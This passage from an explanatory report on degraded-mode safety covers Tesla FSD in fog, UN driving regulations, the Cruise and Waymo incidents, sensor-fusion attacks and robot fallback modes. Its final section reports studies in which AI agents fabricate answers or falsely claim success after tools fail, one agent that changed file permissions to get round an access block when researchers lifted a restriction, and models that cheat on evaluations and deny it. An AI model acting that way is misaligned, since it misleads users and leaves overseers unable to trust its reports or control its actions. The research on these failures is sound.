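Tesla's advertising makes the second misunderstanding more likely. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, the company posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, answered a post about trouble with fog, rain and direct sun by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In an earlier letter, NHTSA objected to a function that it feared would encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD, contrary to Tesla's manuals.

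Musk also wrote, in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, that Tesla gave up radar because its cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. This is a serious argument when it comes to steering, because software has to choose between two sensors when they disagree, and automotive radar is prone to false echoes from bridges and road signs. The argument is much weaker for detecting fog, which hardly affects radar. If radar picks up a vehicle that the cameras can't find, that is good evidence that the cameras are failing, even if the software never uses the echo to steer. Tesla's earlier answers included a document entitled "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has demanded everything connected with it.

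Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved eight of them to 23 September, including those on the crashes, the driver alerts, the radar document and the tuning against false detections. The answers about the intervals and the change of colour were still due in August. In October 2026 the engineering analysis was still under way and had not led to a recall.

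That month a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Nobody had confirmed this from the car's data when Digital Trends described the crash, and so far nothing suggests that poor visibility played a part. If his account is right, even a perfect visibility alert would not have helped him without a chime.

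### UN Regulation 157

A car that lets its driver look away has to meet much stricter rules. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty record. At first it limited speed to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h.

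The regulation requires the car to check continuously for faults and to check its detection range, the distance at which it can reliably recognise a target with sensors that have aged. This range and the surroundings determine the highest speed at which the system may operate, so the car has to slow down in fog. In bad weather, the car must also issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. When it does, it must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens.

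A driver who doesn't respond to a takeover request gets at least ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may stop sooner after a severe failure. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking, so it can travel more than half a kilometre between the request and the stop if it doesn't slow down during the ten seconds. The system has to drive safely over that whole distance with whatever data it has left.

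In the invented low-sun example, a car under this regulation couldn't rely on the driver to avoid the stationary vehicle. Its maker would have had to ensure that it could stop by itself, or that it never reached 30 m/s with so little warning of trouble.

If the car's self-check doesn't recognise the fog, the car won't issue a transition demand or slow down, and its driver may be watching a film. The regulation requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety to an independent technical service before sale, which is a stronger check than an investigation after nine crashes. But few models have offered such a system, so there is little accident data to test it against.

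The contrast with the Tesla case reflects different levels of automation more than different continents. Under a separate rule for Level 2 driver assistance, Regulation 171, the United Nations leaves responsibility with the driver and accepts that the system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions". The Dutch regulator gave FSD provisional approval in April 2026, and a vote on EU-wide approval could come in December at the earliest.

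### Stopping needs data too

Without a driver, the car's last resort is to stop. Regulation 157 lists possible stopping places, from an emergency lane to the car's own lane of travel. The car needs more data to reach the better ones.

| Manoeuvre | What the car has to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over to a shoulder or parking space | Its position, the free space beside it, the traffic behind | It hits something on the way |
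| Stop in its own lane | The course of the lane and the road just ahead | Another vehicle runs into it, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Brake at once and hold the steering | Very little, apart from working brakes | It leaves the lane on a bend, or stops on a railway crossing |

Driving systems step down in the same way as the A330's control laws, in which each lower mode needs less data and offers less. A car that has just lost its cameras can still brake along road it has already scanned, but it can't safely cross another lane without a current view of it.

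Choosing between these manoeuvres also requires valid data, and a wrong choice can do more damage than the original fault, as happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023.

### The Cruise crash

A human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

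Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash and found that one of the car's side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The camera's data was sound, but the software misinterpreted it, and the car had no check that compared its conclusion of a side impact and a clear road with the other evidence that it had just driven over somebody.

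Pulling over was usually a sensible default, because a damaged car in a live lane risks a second crash and San Francisco's fire department had complained for months about robotaxis blocking its crews. But here it was safe only if the car had correctly identified what it had hit and where that person or object was now. Staying put required only that the car had detected a collision, which it had. A rule to choose the manoeuvre that relies on the fewest assumptions, unless the car has positive evidence that another is safe, would have kept it still until a person had looked underneath.

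Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay stopped after a collision of this kind. Cars following such a rule will block a lane after some trivial bumps, but that seems minor compared with the harm the rule prevents.

### Waymo in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing, some of them at junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

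Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog made some cars wait long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations.

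A backlog like this grows quickly. Suppose a team of remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally gets 10. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 for half an hour, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600, and a car that sends a request at the end of the half-hour waits 15 minutes. After the rate drops back to 10, the team needs another 20 minutes to catch up. Because the team would look three-quarters idle in ordinary traffic, a company might well have already reduced its staff.

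Calculating the team's size from the average number of requests assumes that cars run into trouble independently, the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of three identical probes. Cars in different parts of a city usually do, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update affects hundreds at once. Each Waymo that waited was arguably in a minimal risk condition as J3016 defines it, since it was stationary and unlikely to hit anyone, but several at one junction blocked other people, possibly including fire crews. J3016 defines the condition for a single vehicle, so a fleet operator also needs a limit on how many cars may stop in the same few streets.

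### Who is told when there is no driver

A car with no driver has to notify people outside it, starting with remote staff. Waymo's remote staff respond to the car's requests and suggest a path, while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. They depend on the car to send a request, which it won't do if it has misclassified a collision. They also need a working data link, and a power cut that darkens traffic lights can take down mobile phone masts too.

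Police and firefighters are often the first people to reach a stopped car. Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required operators of driverless cars to provide an emergency telephone line and a two-way voice link in each car, so that an officer standing beside it can talk to a person. Officials can also order the operator to keep its fleet out of an area, and the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to comply.

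Officers may have no manual controls for moving some of the newest cars. Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified the car. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports, citing the news site Electrek, that Tesla's guide for emergency services describes how responders can move the car from its touchscreen after verifying their identity through a camera on the door pillar. The guide also allows for driving in moderate fog, rain and snow. Unless responders have another way to get access, smoke or mud on that camera could prevent them from moving the car off the road. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep the rest of its answers confidential.

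Regulators depend on what companies tell them. By the morning after the Cruise crash, many of the company's employees knew the car had dragged a pedestrian, but Cruise's first report to NHTSA left this out. Staff also did not mention it when they showed officials the video, and connection problems seem to have spoiled the playback. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

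Newer rules require more of manufacturers before and after sale. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted Regulation 185, the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, monitor their cars in service, and report on how they perform (UN News, 2026).

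The drafters changed the fallback requirements late in the process. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term implies less safety, and it is probably a more accurate description of a car that has stopped in a traffic lane because it could not reach a safer place.

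China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars in July 2026, and it takes effect a year later. It sets performance requirements for responding to hazards and calls for tests by outside organisations. The United States relies more on investigating cars already on the road and ordering companies to report crashes.

Both approaches depend on the company being able to tell when its cars have lost their view. Tesla's difficulty in picking out the relevant crashes from its own data would weaken a report under Regulation 185, just as it may have weakened NHTSA's count. Regulation 157 already requires a recorder for exchanges between the car and its driver, but that recorder would have no entry for a request the car never made. A log of the estimated visibility range every second, whether or not the car raised an alert, would let an investigator find these missed cases.

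## Learned perception and software agents

An airliner's monitors compare numbers such as speeds and angles, but a camera's data first passes through a neural network, a program that learns from training examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. The network turns the image into a list of objects and distances, so a bad image can reach the controller as an ordinary-looking list, as in the Tesla crashes in fog and glare.

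### An answer for every input

A range check can reject an angle of attack of 50 degrees, but every pixel of a foggy photograph is within its limits. A network that sorts photographs of maize into healthy, drought and weeds will also put a photograph of a shoe into one of those classes. It computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

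An image classifier that uses softmax to convert scores of 2, 1 and 0 into percentages gives the top class 67%. If harsh contrast in an unfamiliar image triples all three scores, the top class gets 95%, although the image contains no better evidence. The percentage compares the classes with each other and doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training data.

Engineers can adjust a model's confidence scores so that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but they do this with familiar data. Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026), in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, warn that the adjustment may fail under the conditions where it is most needed.

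Voting between copies of a network adds little because the copies fail together, like probes that ice over at the same time. If a network misreads 1% of images, identical copies all misread the same 1%, while a majority of three networks with independent errors is wrong on about 0.03%. If separately trained networks share half their errors because they learned from the same data, the majority is wrong on about 0.5%, 17 times the rate with independent errors. Using one AI model to monitor another carries a similar risk. The UK AI Security Institute warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

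### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how far an input lies from the training data. A common design has four steps:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record its features, the numbers it computes just before its answer.
2. They calculate the features' average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together.
3. For a new image with features f, the detector computes the distance d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).
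4. If d exceeds a threshold, the controller treats the network's answer as doubtful.

Suppose two unrelated features have averages of 10 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. An image with features of 16 and 5.5 is three standard deviations out on the first and half a standard deviation out on the second, so its distance d is about 3.0. If the features are normally distributed, about 1% of familiar images are at least that far out. At ten images a second, a threshold at that distance would cause a false alarm about every ten seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps less than it does with random noise, because successive images are nearly identical.

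Engineers can set the false-alarm rate of a detector for unfamiliar images using familiar images alone, but they cannot measure its miss rate for inputs nobody has anticipated. The detector also relies on the network's own features to measure how far an image is from familiar ones. Thin fog that hides a pedestrian can leave an image very close to an ordinary picture of an empty road, so the detector may miss it.

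A detector also needs something to act on its output. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends that for every monitored condition, designers specify the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the event.

### Comparing cameras with radar, and both with physics

Different kinds of sensor seldom fail in the same way, so a disagreement between them is good evidence of a fault. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest dividing the difference between two distance estimates by their combined uncertainty:

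e = |d_camera − d_radar| / (σ_camera + σ_radar).

Suppose the camera network puts a vehicle at 60 m, give or take 3, and the radar puts it at 40 m, give or take 1. The difference is five times the sum of the two margins of error, so at least one sensor is wrong. This comparison can't identify which, but earlier readings often can. If both sensors had the vehicle at 42 m a second earlier, with the gap closing at 2 m/s, it should now be at 40 m. To reach 60 m, it would have had to pull away at about 40 m/s², roughly five times what tyres can manage on dry asphalt. An error that grows slowly enough to look like normal driving would still go undetected, as a slow drift in two airspeed probes can.

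Zhou and colleagues measured how well existing systems combine camera and radar data. They ran five fusion programs on recorded drives, corrupting one sensor's data at a time. The camera attacks included blur, an extra lens, and the kind of shake that sound can cause in a camera's stabiliser. The radar attacks falsified distances, added phantom points or deleted real ones. The table gives the changes for one program that detects objects and another that estimates distances.

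| Corruption | Detection score | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vertical motion blur on the camera | −25% | +412% |
| 70% of radar points deleted | −3% | +3% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | −8% | +13% |

The strengths of the camera and radar attacks aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. Even the mildest vertical blur more than tripled the distance error.

The radar attacks had little effect, but this is limited reassurance because it suggests that the programs make little use of radar. Object detectors of this kind commonly find candidate objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar echoes that match them. If the camera misses a vehicle, the program can discard the echo that would have revealed the mistake. To detect a blinded camera using radar, a designer therefore has to compare the two sensors' data before fusing them. Zhou and colleagues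 propose such comparisons and a switch to a mode that relies mainly on radar, but they haven't tested either.

### When a second model takes over

A system can also respond to a doubtful input by passing it to another model. Hagbe and colleagues built such a system for the phone photographs of maize that Kenyan smallholders take for insurance. A small first model estimates the probability that the crop is damaged. If the probability is above 50%, a second model classifies the cause as drought or weeds. A missed case costs a farmer a payout, so the first model is biased towards passing cases on, and it passed on 86% of them even with clean images.

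The researchers then added heavy random noise to the first model's images to simulate poor camera sensors. The model passed on 96.8% of cases, including 99.7% of the damaged crops. The second model's F1 score, which reflects missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, stayed at 0.877.

The score didn't change because the second model still received clean images. In a separate test with noise on the second model's images, its score fell from 0.932 to 0.745, and its score for drought alone fell from 0.893 to 0.570. Noise on both models' images lowered the score as much as noise on the second model's alone. Stepping down to the second model was safe only because it had its own clean input. Hagbe and colleagues assume that a server supplies this input, but if a phone's sensor is noisy, both models would normally work from the same noisy photograph, which would be a common-mode failure.

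Two other details weaken the result. The second model has no "healthy" answer, so it gives a false damage label to every healthy crop it receives, and with noisy images the first model sent it 89% of the healthy crops. The first model also cannot detect noise. The noise happened to raise its damage estimates, and a single-model version of the system also leaned towards "damaged". A disturbance that lowered the estimates would have made the first model send on fewer cases and miss more damage.

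### Reduced modes for robots

A robot whose perception has become unreliable may have no safe way to stop immediately, because it may be balancing, holding up a person or carrying something dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that the minimal risk condition therefore depends on the task and the robot. It may mean setting down the load, retreating slowly or handing control to a person.

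The survey also argues that a degraded mode needs an explicit capability boundary, a statement of what the robot may still do, and that describing the mode as normal operation with poorer performance isn't enough. For a warehouse robot that has lost its depth camera, the boundary might allow it to lower its load and move slowly over floor it has already scanned, but not to pick up anything new. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a precedent from driving research, the "Restricted Operational Domain", which is a smaller set of conditions in which a car with a degraded subsystem may still drive.

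Other proposals would let software check such a boundary. In *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (2026), a robot can tolerate the loss of some devices only if no active task depends on any of them and it still performs above a set threshold. *ECM Contracts* (2026) would have each software module in a robot declare how it can fail, how often it may retry, how it stops safely and when it hands over to a person.

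A system should return to normal operation only when there is evidence that the cause of the fault has gone, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This is stricter than the usual aviation rule, which requires the data to look good for a set time. If dust on a lens caused the fault, thirty seconds of plausible images don't show that the lens is clean, but a correct reading of a test pattern is much better evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that someone must renew the robot's authority to act and designers should limit automatic recovery attempts.

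A network shouldn't be the only check on its own recovery, because it would repeat its own errors. *Physical AI* recommends independent checks by geometry, force or touch. For example, if a network's output indicates that the gripper is holding a 300-gram cup, a force sensor in the wrist should register about 3 newtons more than before.

When a person takes over, the robot should give them much the same information a pilot needs after a reversion, including the hazard, the remaining options and the time left. Because the person may not respond, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) requires a robot with degraded performance to keep itself in a safe state if the handover fails. These are design arguments, and neither survey tests whether robots designed this way have fewer accidents.

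### Software agents and failed tools

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files, querying databases or calling web services. The tools' results are its sensor data, and they can be missing, outdated or incomplete.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks and made a tool fail in 2,100 runs. The agents still got the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, and in the rest they reported the problem or gave no result. One agent gave a company's total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half the rows.

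The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned partial data without an error, 38% of runs ended in a made-up answer. When the operating system refused access to a file, 15% of runs ended in a made-up answer and 78% in an honest report of failure. To check that the returned content caused the difference, the researchers changed only what the tool returned and kept the tasks and the point of failure the same. Misleading partial data led to made-up answers in 35% of runs, and an explicit refusal did so in 16%.

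In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper split when they tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with tools that never returned a usable value. None of the answers was dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45% were when it reported success with the value blacked out. That figure probably overstates the harm, because the researchers also counted answers that merely repeated the unusable content, and a user who reads that a balance is "[REDACTED]" can see that something is wrong.

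Software agents can report success after a tool fails, even when the error message is clear. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models an obvious tool failure and collected 3,600 responses. Without special instructions, 23% of responses falsely claimed success. Nearly all of these errors came from prompts that pressured the model, for instance by forcing it to choose between answers or asking it to hide the failure. In the three models tested first, forced choices produced false claims 85% of the time, while neutral prompts produced almost none.

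Giving the model an approved way to report failure helped more than telling it to be honest.

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction to be open about failures (Zhu and colleagues) | False claims of success | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| Report with four fixed fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action (Zhu and colleagues) | False claims of success | 22.8% | 0.8% |
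| Required line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" (Sethi and colleagues) | Dishonest answers | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Second model that checks answers against the tools' results (Kaynar and colleagues) | Made-up answers | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Other software can also read the required status line as an annunciation. More than 99% of answers marked "FAILED" were honest, while nearly half of those without the line were made up.

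These remedies may also cause needless reversions. Sethi et al. and Zhu et al. tested only failed tools, so their results don't show how often a model with the new instructions would reject good data. None of the three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

Partial data remains the hardest case. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the checking model reduced made-up answers after partial data only from 38% to 32%. It ran only after an error appeared, and it never ran in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. Even when it ran, the wrong total matched the rows the agent had received. Telling the agent never to invent values didn't help either, because it hadn't noticed that anything was missing. A check would probably work better in the tool, which could report how many rows it should have returned.

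Asking an agent afterwards whether it broke the rules is a weak safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute found that models didn't reliably admit to breaking a test's rules when asked, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The Institute also reported in December 2026 that human oversight based on an AI's visible reasoning is becoming less reliable.

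### How far the comparison with aircraft goes

Software agents and aircraft are both vulnerable to bad data marked as good. On Qantas 72, a faulty unit marked false values as valid, and the agents did worst when a tool presented a useless or incomplete result as a success. The remedies are also similar: an accurate validity flag at the source, a named reduced mode and a notice that the mode is in force. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, similarly forbids software from reporting missing evidence as success.

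A software agent's safe limits are harder to define than an aircraft's. Engineers can state an airliner's limits in degrees, knots and g, and regulators certify the aircraft against them, but nobody has a comparable formula for whether a summary is accurate or an email is appropriate. Runtime assurance can therefore enforce only narrow limits on an agent, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted commands.

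Agents also have no fixed list of modes, whereas the A330's designers decided in advance which faults lead to which control law. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard instructions in nine frameworks for building agents and found that none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails. The agent has to improvise, perhaps with another tool, older data or a guess.

An agent that improvises around an error can undo a protection. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing the permissions on a file they couldn't open. When they lifted that block, one model, DeepSeek-V4, went from 10% to 82% correct on the affected tasks. Changing the permissions counts as a recovery when the lock is a fault, but in an office somebody may have locked the file on purpose, and the error message can be the same. By contrast, an A330 that has latched into alternate law can't cancel the reversion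 by itself.

Stopping is usually easier for a software agent than for an aircraft, although an agent that stops halfway may have paid for an order without placing it. An agent that only looks something up may need just two modes, one for answering and one for reporting that the data is missing.
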